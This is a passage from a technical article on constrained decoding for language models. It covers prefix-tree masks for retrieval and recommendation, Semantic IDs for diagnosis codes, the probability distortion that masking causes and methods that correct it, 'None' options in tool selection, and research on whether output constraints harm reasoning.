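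How fast an ordinary processor is by comparison depends on how the software uses it. In Google's test, the accelerator stopped at every step and waited for the mask. Fang and colleagues had an ordinary processor search the tree while the graphics processor ran the model, which was the fastest of the 36 versions they tried. With few requests at a time, generating a token took about 1.7 times as long as without constraints, compared with about 5 times for a simple version on the graphics processor. Their model writes long pages and considers only three versions of each, so it has far fewer branches to check at each step than YouTube's model.

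LinkedIn uses up to 1,800 beams for one request. *Efficient Wide-Beam Generative Retrieval with Model-Native Trie Decoding and Shared-Context Attention* (Jhaveri, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the prefix tree on the graphics processor as part of the model. It handled up to 5.57 times as many requests as a system that checked the tree in separate Python code. That figure also includes the effect of a second improvement, which stops the model from reading the same prompt again for every beam.

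### Use on YouTube

YouTube used STATIC to supply additional recommendations for a feed of short videos, and allowed only videos from the previous seven days. All of the model's recommendations met this rule. In a live comparison, views of videos up to seven days old rose by 5.1%, and the share of recommendations that users clicked rose by 0.15% (confidence interval 0.01% to 0.29%).

One would expect a source that supplies only new videos to increase their views. The experiment measured the effect of adding that source to the feed, so it doesn't show how much the mask contributed compared with another way of finding new videos. The small rise in clicks at least suggests that users didn't like the feed less.

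*Vectorizing the Trie* also describes a test with products the model had never seen in training. When the model could recommend anything from the catalogue, it never ranked the right new product first. When the mask allowed only the newest 2% of products, it did so for 4.29% of customers in beauty, 1.24% in sports and 4.39% in toys. Random guesses from the same 2% would have been right 0.27 to 0.42% of the time. The mask helped a lot by excluding older products, since the right answer was always a new one, but the model still did better than chance, probably because new products share codes with older ones.

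### New, expired and unavailable items

With GENRE, adding a page requires only adding its title to the prefix tree. De Cao and colleagues tried this with 50 Wikipedia pages created after the training data ended. GENRE found the right page for all 19 names that matched the title exactly and for 14 of the other 31.

A new product similarly gets its Semantic ID from the existing codebooks, so the model doesn't need retraining for each addition. But the codebooks suit the catalogue less well as it changes. *From a Static Multi-Level Small Semantic Codebook to a Dynamic Single-Level Large* (2026) explains that giving an existing item a better ID also changes the answer the model learned to write for it.

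STATIC builds its table before the model runs, and Google leaves updating it during use to future work. Until the table is rebuilt, newly published videos can't appear and newly expired ones remain allowed.

Shopify's system separates the catalogue from facts that change more often. It uses one prefix tree for all requests and a separate index for each property, such as country or stock. Each index lists the values that occur below every branch of the tree. The software can update the stock index without rebuilding the rest, and building that index took 7.8 seconds in a test with 338 million branches.

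Combining two indexes can let through a branch that contains no suitable item. Suppose a customer in Canada wants something from shop 7. A branch might contain a coat from another shop that is available in Canada and a coat from shop 7 that isn't. The branch passes both checks although neither coat is suitable, so the software has to check the finished results again.

On Uber Eats, the list of allowed stores shrinks as the model writes, because a page may show each store only once and at most one store from a chain. Fang and colleagues number all the IDs in the order they appear in the tree, so each branch covers an unbroken range of numbers. The software then counts the available and used IDs in that range.

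Suppose a tree has IDs 0 to 4. IDs 1, 2 and 4 are available to the customer, and the page already contains 1 and 2. The branch with IDs 0 to 2 has two available IDs, both already used, so the mask forbids it. The branch with IDs 3 and 4 has one available ID, which is unused, so the mask allows it. If no store is left, the software prevents the model from starting another entry. This avoids the forced choice in the kidney failure example.

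### Semantic IDs for diagnoses

A model can also write diagnoses as Semantic IDs, which software then translates back into the official codes. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a system called SemICD (*Beyond ICD Codes*).

For every diagnosis code, they compiled a profile with its official description, its place in the classification and its synonyms. An existing model turned each profile into a list of numbers. Software then sorted the codes by similarity into up to 128 groups, and split each group the same way twice more. The three group numbers form the Semantic ID, and the few codes that still share all three get an extra token.

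| ICD code | Diagnosis | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|
| I50.21 | Acute systolic heart failure | (40, 109, 0) |
| I50.31 | Acute diastolic heart failure | (40, 109, 1) |
| I50.22 | Chronic systolic heart failure | (40, 110, 0) |

The official codes put the two systolic forms together, while the Semantic IDs put the two acute forms together.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four small models to write the Semantic IDs of all the diagnoses from a hospital stay, given its summary. They also trained the models to turn profiles into IDs and IDs into profiles. For comparison, they trained the same four models to write ordinary ICD codes. They used two collections of American hospital records and measured the F1 score over all the codes together, on a scale of 0 to 100.

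| Model | Older records: ICD codes → Semantic IDs | Newer records: ICD codes → Semantic IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.15 → 53.65 | 53.40 → 56.35 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.41 → 57.69 | 58.17 → 59.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 49.16 → 52.96 | 48.54 → 56.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.08 → 56.58 | 57.14 → 58.87 |

The improvement can't come from preventing invented codes, because the models that wrote ordinary ICD codes were also restricted to valid ones. The study didn't test either method without this restriction, so it doesn't show how much the restriction helped.

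Further tests with the smallest model on the newer records show which parts of SemICD mattered:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ICD codes | 53.40 |
| Semantic IDs assigned to diagnoses at random | 53.74 |
| A single new token for each diagnosis | 54.00 |
| Semantic IDs without the practice on profiles | 54.30 |
| Full system | 56.35 |

When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the Semantic IDs, nearly all of the improvement disappeared, so the model benefits from similar diagnoses sharing codes. But meaningful IDs without the practice on profiles added only 0.9 points, so most of the gain required both. The models that wrote ordinary ICD codes had no such practice. It might have helped them too, so a fairer comparison would train them on the same profiles.

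Semantic IDs helped little with rare diagnoses. About 70% of all codes appeared at most ten times in the training data, and for these the smallest model's score rose only from 3.53 to 4.15. Even with the best of the four models, about 39% of the codes assigned to the newer records were valid but wrong.

Writing a diagnosis in stages also creates a new kind of error. If a patient has acute systolic heart failure and the model writes 40 and then 110, the mask will no longer allow 109, so that beam can't produce the correct diagnosis. The system keeps only four beams, so it may not have another that starts correctly.

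## Soccer shoes: how masking can favour an unlikely term

A mask removes invalid terms, but it can also change which valid term is most probable. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks for something related to soccer shoes. The shop's catalogue contains "used soccer shoes", "soccer gloves" and "used shirts", but not "soccer shoes".

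Each word is one token. The model's first word is "soccer" (probability 0.6) or "used" (0.4). After "soccer", the next word is "shoes" (0.9) or "gloves" (0.1). After "used", it is "soccer" (0.9) or "shirts" (0.1), and after "used soccer", it is "shoes" (0.9) or "gloves" (0.1).

| Output | Without a mask | With a mask | Conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| soccer shoes (not in the catalogue) | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
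| used soccer shoes | 0.324 | 0.36 | 0.764 |
| soccer gloves | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.142 |
| used shirts | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.094 |
| used soccer gloves (not in the catalogue) | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional distribution is the model's probabilities for the valid terms, rescaled once so that they sum to one. The three products have a total probability of 0.424, so "used soccer shoes" gets 0.324 / 0.424 = 0.764. It remains 5.4 times as probable as "soccer gloves", as it was without a mask. Step-by-step masking makes "soccer gloves" the most probable product, and the difference between the last two columns is the distortion.

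Both "soccer" and "used" can begin a product name, so the mask changes nothing at the first step. After "soccer", the mask allows only "gloves", so "soccer gloves" gains the 0.54 probability that "soccer shoes" had. The conditional distribution instead divides that probability among all three products.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives the general rule that masking divides each valid output's probability by the product of the feasible masses along its path. For "soccer gloves" that product is 0.1, so its probability rises tenfold. For "used soccer shoes" it is 0.9, so its probability rises by a ninth. The conditional distribution instead multiplies every valid term's probability by the same factor, 1 / 0.424, or about 2.4.

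A correct first step would take into account how much valid probability lies further along each branch. *Attention Meets Reachability* states the exact correction:

$$p(t \mid h, \text{valid}) = p(t \mid h) \cdot \frac{S(h, t)}{S(h)}$$

*S* is the probability that the model will finish with a valid term if it continues without a mask. After "soccer" it is 0.1, and after "used" it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Multiplying each by the probability of its first word gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "soccer" and 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 for "used", so the model should begin with "soccer" only 14% of the time. This is easy to calculate for three products, but for millions the software would have to add up the probabilities of far too many continuations.

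### How large the distortion can be

Ye and colleagues relate the possible distortion to *p_b*, the probability that the model without a mask would write something invalid. They measure distortion by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For any value of *p_b*, they prove that there is a model and a list for which

$$\text{KL}(\text{conditional} \parallel \text{masked}) \ge \Omega\left(\ln \frac{1}{1 - p_b}\right)$$

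where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of".

The proof constructs such a model from two tokens, "a" and "b". Suppose the model writes "aa" and "ab" with probability 0.05 each, "ba" with 0.0009 and "bb" with 0.8991, and the list contains every term except "bb". Conditional on the term being valid, "ba" has a probability of 0.9%. But the mask allows "b" as the first token, which the model picks 90% of the time, and then forces "a" as the second. The masked model therefore writes "ba", the least probable valid term, 90% of the time.

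The theorem shows that some models with a high *p_b* suffer from this bias, not that all do, although Ye and colleagues call it universal. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to first words that begin no listed term, and everything it might write after the other first words is valid. The mask then removes probability only at the first step, and the result is exactly the conditional distribution. Distortion arises when some branches lose a larger share of their probability than others.

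The same quantity also limits the divergence to at most ln(1/(1 − *p_b*)), because masking never gives a valid term a lower probability than the model itself does. "Used soccer shoes", for example, could not have fallen below 0.324, whatever the other branches looked like. (The next case covers a related proof, that masking does not lower accuracy.) If a model writes valid terms 95% of the time without a mask, the limit is about 0.05, so masking can cause very little distortion.

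### From 0.20% to 57.70%

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) found the same effect in a model that completes programs. In its example, a programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a Python library, wants the rank of a matrix. Older versions had a function called `matrix_rank`, which now exists only as `linalg.matrix_rank`.

| Function | Exists in version 2.0 | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
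| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44% | 0 |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The model begins with `matrix` 60.46% of the time, and the mask allows this because `matrix_power` exists. After `matrix_`, the model assigns `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the mask blocks it. The most probable result is therefore `matrix_power`, which multiplies a matrix by itself, although the model's own probabilities favour the correct function by almost a hundred to one.

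### Scoring every term

If the list is short, software can avoid the problem by calculating the model's probability for each complete term and rescaling once, which gives the exact conditional distribution. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested this method on five sets of texts with 3 to 151 possible labels. They used eleven open models, nine of which are included in their main averages.

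Scoring complete labels gave an accuracy of 72.3%, the same as step-by-step masking. Without any constraint, it was 72.4%. The prompt listed the labels and the models nearly always wrote one of them, so the mask had little probability to redistribute. Distortion is a smaller risk in tasks like this than with a catalogue the model has never seen.

The scores were still useful as a measure of confidence. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher score about 76% of the time. The figure was 59 to 66% when the models were asked to state their confidence, and 57% when confidence was measured by how often ten random answers agreed. Multiplying the masked probabilities along each path worked as well as exact scoring, which again suggests that there was little distortion in these tasks.

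Cook and Song also propose a faster version that scores only the tokens at which the tree branches and skips any that the list forces. This saved 88 to 96% of the steps on the three largest sets of labels with no loss of accuracy. On the soccer catalogue, however, it would bring the distortion back. "Gloves" is the only word allowed after "soccer", so the software would score "soccer gloves" at 0.6 and leave out the low probability of "gloves", which a correction needs.

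Another option is to replace each label with a single token, such as a letter. A mask then cannot force an unlikely ending, because no tokens follow the first. But this lowered average accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points.

### Accepting some answers and rejecting others

Scoring every term isn't practical for six million Wikipedia titles. Ye and colleagues' method, called DISC, uses ordinary masking but rejects some of the results:

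1. The software generates a term with the mask on and multiplies together the feasible masses of all the steps. The product is the term's weight.
2. It accepts the term with a probability equal to that weight.
3. If it rejects the term, it tries again, up to a set number of times.
4. If it has rejected every attempt, it generates the same number of new terms and picks one at random in proportion to their weights.

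In the soccer example, masking produces "soccer gloves" 60% of the time, but the software accepts it only one time in ten, or in 6% of all attempts. Masking produces "used soccer shoes" 36% of the time, and the software accepts it nine times in ten, or in 32.4% of all attempts. The accepted terms therefore occur in the same proportions as the model's own probabilities for them.

Without a limit on attempts, the average number needed is 1 / (1 − *p_b*), or about 2.4 here. If only 1% of the model's probability lies on valid terms, the average is 100. A limit reduces the computation but leaves some distortion, because the last step only approximates the right proportions.

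DISC also replaces the prefix tree with a faster check. It keeps all the terms in a sorted array on the graphics processor. At each step it takes the 50 most probable tokens, adds each one to the text so far and looks up all 50 beginnings at once. Each lookup is a binary search, which halves the remaining list with each comparison, so six million titles need about 23 comparisons. DISC can miss a valid token that isn't among the 50. In tests on marked names, checking 1,000 tokens instead of 50 made little difference to the scores, but the limit might matter more for a list of very unusual terms.

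Ye and colleagues tested DISC on four tasks. For two of them, finding the pages for marked names and finding relevant pages, they used the models behind GENRE, the system that writes Wikipedia titles. For the other two, they prompted Llama 3.2 3B with three examples of each task. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | No mask | Mask | DISC, limit of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked names, first model | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
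| Marked names, second model | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.789 |
| Relevant pages, 11 datasets | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Entities for search queries | 0.340 | 0.600 | 0.735 |
| Pages for checking climate claims | 0.160 | 0.271 | 0.295 |

The largest gain came with search queries, where the model had no training on the list and often wrote titles that weren't on it. DISC took 77 seconds on these queries, compared with 172 for the prefix tree, because its faster check saved more time than the extra attempts added. On the climate claims, DISC was slower, taking 305 seconds compared with 235 for the prefix tree.

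These comparisons use a weak form of masking, since the software followed only one unfinished title at a time. Beam search, which GENRE normally uses, can recover from a bad first word. Raising DISC's limit from one attempt to two improved the second model's average on marked names from 0.776 to 0.785 with a single beam, but only from 0.807 to 0.809 with two. Someone who wants only the best term from a long list may therefore get most of the benefit from beam search.

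### Going back

AdapTrack corrects the distortion by deleting words. When the mask has removed most of the probability on a branch, it usually returns to an earlier point and chooses again.

Suppose the software has written "soccer" and finds that 90% of what could follow is forbidden. It lowers the probability of "soccer" from 0.6 to 0.06. It hasn't yet checked what can follow "used", so it leaves that probability at 0.4. The share of "soccer" is now 0.06 / 0.46, or 13%. The software originally chose "soccer" with probability 0.6, so it keeps the word with probability 0.13 / 0.6, or 22%, and otherwise switches to "used". In the PyTorch example, the probability of `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the software keeps it less than one time in a hundred.

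Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions from the first version of TensorFlow, another Python library. The second version keeps them only under longer names that begin with `compat.v1`. The models had to supply the longer name, but the program did not show which version was in use, while the mask included that information. A second test used 1,000 real programs from GitHub.

| Model | 419 functions: mask → AdapTrack | Real programs: mask → AdapTrack |
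|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 18.4% → 54.9% | 35.6% → 49.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 11.0% → 50.6% | 31.1% → 41.9% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 10.3% → 45.4% | 29.8% → 41.4% |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 21.2% → 60.9% | 34.4% → 46.8% |

Both tests concentrate on renamed functions, where one would expect masking to do badly, so the gains would be smaller on ordinary programs. But they show that the models often gave the right name a high probability and masking prevented them from writing it.

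AdapTrack ran the model about 60% more often than masking did in the test with the longer names, and about 20% more often when the original names were valid. Backtracking by at most four or eight tokens gave most of the benefit. The proof of correctness covers only explored branches. AdapTrack treats unexplored branches as entirely valid, so a single answer is drawn from only an approximation of the conditional distribution.

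### Grammar-aligned decoding

In 2024, Park and colleagues coined the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for producing valid outputs in the same relative proportions as the unconstrained model. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that they multiply each token's probability by its "expected future grammaticality", which is the quantity *S* from the soccer example, applied to any grammar.

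Their method, ASAp, estimates that quantity from earlier outputs. It records every forbidden continuation it encounters, subtracts the lost probability from the branches that lead there, and uses the corrected estimates for the next output for the same prompt. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this is slow when there are many different errors, because ASAp has to discover each one separately.

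According to Li and colleagues, ASAp never goes back within an output, so its first answer is the same as ordinary masking's. This makes it a poor fit for a hospital that needs one set of codes for each report. In their tests, even with 2,000 outputs for most problems, ASAp's distribution was on average no closer to the right one than masking's, while AdapTrack's was closer.

It did help with a problem designed to show the distortion. A model has to write five random binary digits, and the only string allowed to begin with 0 is 00000. There are 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, but with a mask the model writes 00000 half the time.

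*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a method that gives exact results. It lets the model write, discards any invalid output and starts again. It also stores the invalid beginning in a prefix tree and removes its probability from later attempts, so the model can't produce that beginning again.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a very small second model before the first request. Using 1,000 outputs that the main model wrote without a mask, they train it to predict from the current position in the grammar whether the text will end up valid. Its prediction then adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that the mask allows. On grammars for database queries and for expressions with binary numbers, the divergence was a quarter to a fifth of what masking produced. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, compared with up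 to 20 times for ASAp.

They did not test the method on lists of terms, where it could have a particular weakness because its correction depends on the position in the grammar, not on the request. For example, "Soccer" is a poor beginning when the customer wants shoes but a good one when the customer wants gloves.

*GrammarRL* changes the model instead. During training, the model generates text with the mask applied and receives a reward for the complete output, so it can learn to avoid beginnings that lead to bad endings. This requires access to the model and a way to score its answers.

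### When nothing on the list is right

All of these corrections assume that the right term is on the list. Suppose the shop sells out of used soccer shoes and only "soccer gloves" and "used shirts" remain. Their original probabilities are 0.06 and 0.04, so the conditional distribution gives them 60% and 40%. Masking gives the same probabilities, so it causes no distortion, but the customer who asked for shoes is still certain to get gloves or a shirt.

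As in the kidney failure example, the mask hides the error. Without it, the model would have written "soccer shoes" more than half the time, and a lookup would have caught that.

### A "none of these" entry

An entry such as "none of these" helps only if models use it when they should. In the test with Brazilian search terms, models seldom chose the empty answer the prompt offered. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested what happens when a mask enforces a list that contains such an entry.

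Lee paired each of 200 user requests with two lists of ten tools. One list contained the right tool and the other didn't, so the right answer for the second list was "None". The prompt explained this option, and the mask allowed "None" as well as the ten names. Three small Qwen3 models answered in English and Korean, with and without the mask.

| Model and language | Correct "None": free → mask | Correct tool: free → mask |
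|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% → 35.5% | 26.0% → 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% → 63.5% | 18.5% → 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% → 50.5% | 33.8% → 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% → 48.5% | 30.9% → 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% → 48.2% | 12.9% → 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% → 59.7% | 6.0% → 68.7% |

The mask always helped when a suitable tool existed. When none did, it clearly reduced the rate of correct refusals in four of the six cases, by up to 29.5 percentage points.

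Part of the change comes from stopping the model after one short answer, which a mask does as well as restricting it to the list. Lee therefore added a version without a mask that stopped at the end of the first line. Stopping early alone raised the largest model's score for choosing tools in English from 12.9% to 66.6%. For the smallest model in Korean, it lowered correct refusals by 20 points and the mask raised them by 19.5, so comparing the masked model only with the original would have shown almost no effect. The mask corrected 698 refusals relative to the shortened version, and 545 of these had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the mask repairs unreadable output and doesn't improve the model's judgement.

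One possible reason for the lost refusals is that a model can decline in many ways, while the list contains only one. Suppose the model gives "None" a probability of 0.25, other ways of declining 0.45 and the tools 0.30. Without a mask, it would decline 70% of the time. With a mask that removes the other ways of declining, it would name a tool about 55% of the time (0.30 / 0.55).

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar drop. Qwen2.5-3B's score for recognising that no tool was suitable fell from 83.6% to 60.9% with an enum that included "None". But on another benchmark, the same technique raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1%. These are all small models, and larger ones may handle a "None" entry better.

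A list still needs such an entry, but a developer could also run the model without a mask first to check whether anything on the list fits, and switch the mask on only if something does. Lee did not test this. Even without a mask, the models in the study failed to decline in 23 to 43% of the cases where they should have.

### Low probability as a warning

The total probability of the valid terms could help to detect a forced choice. It was 0.424 while used soccer shoes were in stock and fell to 0.10 when they sold out. The rescaled probabilities can't reveal this. If the shop sold only soccer gloves, their rescaled probability would be 100% whatever the customer wanted.

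Calculating the total for a long list takes a lot of computation, but the software can record how much probability the mask removes while generating an answer. DISC's weight is one such record, at 0.1 for "soccer gloves" and 0.9 for "used soccer shoes". A shop could therefore send low-weight answers to a person. Ye and colleagues used the weight to accept or reject terms and did not test it as a warning.

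Lee's data provide some evidence for this. When the mask removed less than about 48% of the first-token probability, the share removed had no relation to how much the mask harmed refusals. Above that threshold, the harm rose steeply with the share removed. The threshold is a rough estimate (confidence interval 32–52%), and Lee ran this analysis only after seeing the main results.

Looking only at the first token would also miss the soccer example, where the mask removes nothing until the second word. The mask can also remove a lot of probability for harmless reasons. When Lee sent the same requests in the usual chat format, the models tended to begin with the word "tool:" before giving a name. The median share that the mask would remove at the first token was then between 85 and 100%, depending on the model and language, compared with 27 to 80% in the earlier format. The mask also removes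 probability when a model favours a synonym, such as *Kidney Stones* for *Kidney Calculi*.

The warning can also miss errors, because the mask removes very little probability when a model gives almost all of it to a valid but wrong term. A developer would therefore have to set the threshold by testing it on examples with known answers, including some for which no term is right.

### When constraints help

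Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, argue that a constraint helps only when three sets match: what the model is likely to write, what would be acceptable and what the constraint allows. The most harmful mismatch in their tests was a constraint that forbade acceptable answers.

One study tested software that checks types in TypeScript programs as a model generates them. The checker doesn't support calling a function before its definition, although TypeScript allows this. In one task, a model without the constraint called `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. With the constraint on, the model had already written `is` when the checker blocked the rest of the name. The model completed the name as `isNaN`, for the same reason that the shop recommended gloves. `isNaN` is a built-in function that tests whether something is not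 a number. The program passed the type check but gave wrong answers.

In most comparisons across six models, programs were correct more often when written without the constraint. For Qwen2.5 32B, 82.3% of programs passed all the tests on one benchmark without the constraint, and 72.3% passed with it. Training that model to write programs the checker accepts raised the pass rate with the constraint to 77.6%.

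Going back also helps with this problem. Li and colleagues used a repaired version of the same checker with Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, which solved 65.4% of the tasks without it, 64.2% with ordinary masking and 69.2% with AdapTrack. But AdapTrack only improves the choice among programs the checker allows, so it can't restore a correct program that the checker rejects. For StarCoder2 on a second benchmark, it reached 54.4%, still below the 56.7% without any constraint.

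Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple format for settings files, to test a constraint that allows every acceptable output. Enforcing the complete grammar raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B, and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It made no difference to a newer model with 80 billion parameters, which rarely made syntax errors.

They then changed the grammar to forbid a space before the equals sign. The space has no meaning in TOML, so the model could still express everything. Forbidding comments did no harm, but forbidding the space lowered the newest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because the model failed to finish in time.

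The word "only" in the argument is too strong if it means that the model must have already learned the list. In the test with search queries, Llama often wrote titles that didn't exist, yet the mask still improved its score greatly. A mask can help a model that makes many invalid guesses, as long as the list contains the right answers in a form the model is likely to write. The experiment with the equals sign suggests that developers should check details such as spaces and capital letters in the list before blaming the model for poor choices.

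## Last letters: does constraining the output harm reasoning?

A mask can make a model choose the wrong item from a list. Some researchers suspect that constraints also make models reason worse, and much of the evidence comes from a simple word puzzle. The model receives four names, such as Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen, and has to join their last letters, which gives "nrdn". Models process text as tokens rather than letters, so they usually do better if they write down the last letter of each name first.

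In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues gave five models this puzzle and six other tasks. In one version, the model answered in free text and a second model extracted the answer. In another, the prompt asked for JSON with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. A third used JSON mode, a setting meant to ensure valid JSON.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
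|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning and that stricter ones generally do more harm.

Tam and colleagues found that constraining the output improved accuracy when the answer had to come from a list. On a task with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text, 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. They think the smaller set of possible answers prevented errors, but part of the difference may come from the grading. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in the records that the second model sometimes added a phrase such as "the final answer that matches the given list" before a correct diagnosis, which made the diagnosis harder to match.

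### No room to reason

One explanation is that the format made the model answer before it had reasoned. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field. A model generates each word from the text that comes before it, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that constraining a model's output can limit its reasoning. If the output can only be an item from a finite list, the model has a fixed number of steps, however long the question is. For a yes-or-no question it has one. A single step of a model with a fixed number of layers can only do what a shallow circuit can do. Such a circuit can't work out, for every network of one-way streets, whether a route exists between two places, provided that two classes of problems are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody had proved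 when the paper appeared. If the model can write out intermediate steps, the limit disappears, because it can follow an algorithm one step at a time.

This applies to any closed vocabulary if the mask is on from the first token. But it concerns problems of unlimited size, so it doesn't predict how often a model will fail with four names.

### Shifted probabilities

Another explanation is the distortion from the previous case. If a model would most likely begin with "Let's" but has to begin with a brace, it continues from text to which it assigns a low probability. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes letting the model write a free draft first and then a constrained answer based on it. The draft makes the valid tokens more probable, so the mask removes less probability.

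On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid JSON from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion. However, a draft also gives the model room to reason, so these gains fit the first explanation equally well.

### Prompts that were not comparable

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blames the prompts. He works for .txt, which develops software for constrained output, so he has an interest in the result, but his main objection is easy to check. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not mention JSON, identify the tool or list the fields to fill in.

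Kurt repeated the puzzle with a prompt that showed the model the fields and a worked example. Llama scored 73% without a mask and 77% with one that required the answer to be four capital letters. The difference is about six of the 150 questions, so the test is better evidence that the mask did no harm than that it helped.

He also found that the score depended heavily on how the answers were read. The same free-text answers scored 35% when software accepted only the exact wording the prompt asked for, 57% when a second model extracted them, and 61% when the software also accepted variants such as "e-S-S-E".

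Tam and colleagues assumed that JSON mode worked like constrained decoding, but Kurt says it refers to extra training and guarantees nothing about the output. When Tam and colleagues tried a newer OpenAI feature that does enforce a schema, GPT-4o mini scored 86.1% on the last-letter puzzle, compared with 83.1% in free text. It did slightly worse on GSM8K, scoring 91.7% with the schema compared with 94.6% in free text.

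### Separating the prompt from the mask

Measuring how much of the loss comes from the mask requires comparing masked and unmasked answers to the same prompt. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) did this with six open models, three sets of reasoning questions and four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and turning on the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, only 3 showed the effect solely when the mask was on. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a separate causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

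Lee and colleagues also tested four commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing when asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics problems when a mask forced it to write in XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation. The mask for JSON caused no such drop, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model mainly on JSON.

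### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, in *Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?*, argued that the dispute mixes up three kinds of constraint:

- A format constraint fixes the form of the output but not its content. For example, the answer must be in a JSON field, which can hold any text.
- A validity constraint also excludes answers that can't be right. In the puzzle with four names, the answer must have exactly four letters.
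- A reasoning constraint restricts how the model reasons, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

A closed vocabulary is a validity constraint, since it excludes every answer that isn't on the list.

The experiments used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten attempted the tasks, and the largest only extracted answers from the others' reasoning. The four benchmarks were the last-letters puzzle with four names, a new version with eight names, GSM8K, and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. The table gives the results for four names when the model reasoned freely and then wrote its answer in JSON. The figures after ± are standard deviations over nine wordings of the prompt.

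| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 ± 5.4% | 53.6 ± 5.4% | 71.0 ± 3.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.2 ± 8.0% | 56.4 ± 6.9% | 59.6 ± 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 50.1 ± 21.9% | 63.0 ± 2.2% | 75.5 ± 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6 ± 0.9% | 87.6 ± 0.9% | 92.8 ± 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9 ± 0.8% | 94.7 ± 0.4% | 95.7 ± 0.3% |

With the same prompt and expected format, the average score with format and validity constraints was never lower than without a mask, on either version of the puzzle or on GSM8K. The largest gain from a validity constraint was Llama's 17.4 points. Results varied a lot between prompt wordings, and for Qwen3 4B the spread was larger than the gain. But every column uses the same nine wordings, so the spread reflects the models' sensitivity to the prompt more than whether the mask helped.

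Some of the corrections are trivial. One answer without the validity constraint was "h e n e", and the mask removed the spaces, which a line of ordinary code could also do. In one of the more interesting cases, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a correctly but then answered "oya" without the constraint. The mask didn't let it stop after three letters, so it wrote "oyaa" instead.

The gains also depend on strict grading. When Gemma 2 9B had to put its reasoning inside JSON, it scored 0% on GSM8K without a mask and 86.7% with one. The 0% score was due to formatting, not bad arithmetic. Only 0.2% of the unmasked answers had exactly the required form, and the graders rejected correct JSON if the model had wrapped it in code fences. With more lenient grading, the difference would have been much smaller.

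For some models, accuracy depends far more on where they reason than on the mask. On the four-name puzzle, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% with both constraints when it had to reason inside a JSON field, and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Newer models showed smaller gaps, and Qwen3 8B did slightly better inside JSON (79.6% versus 76.4%).

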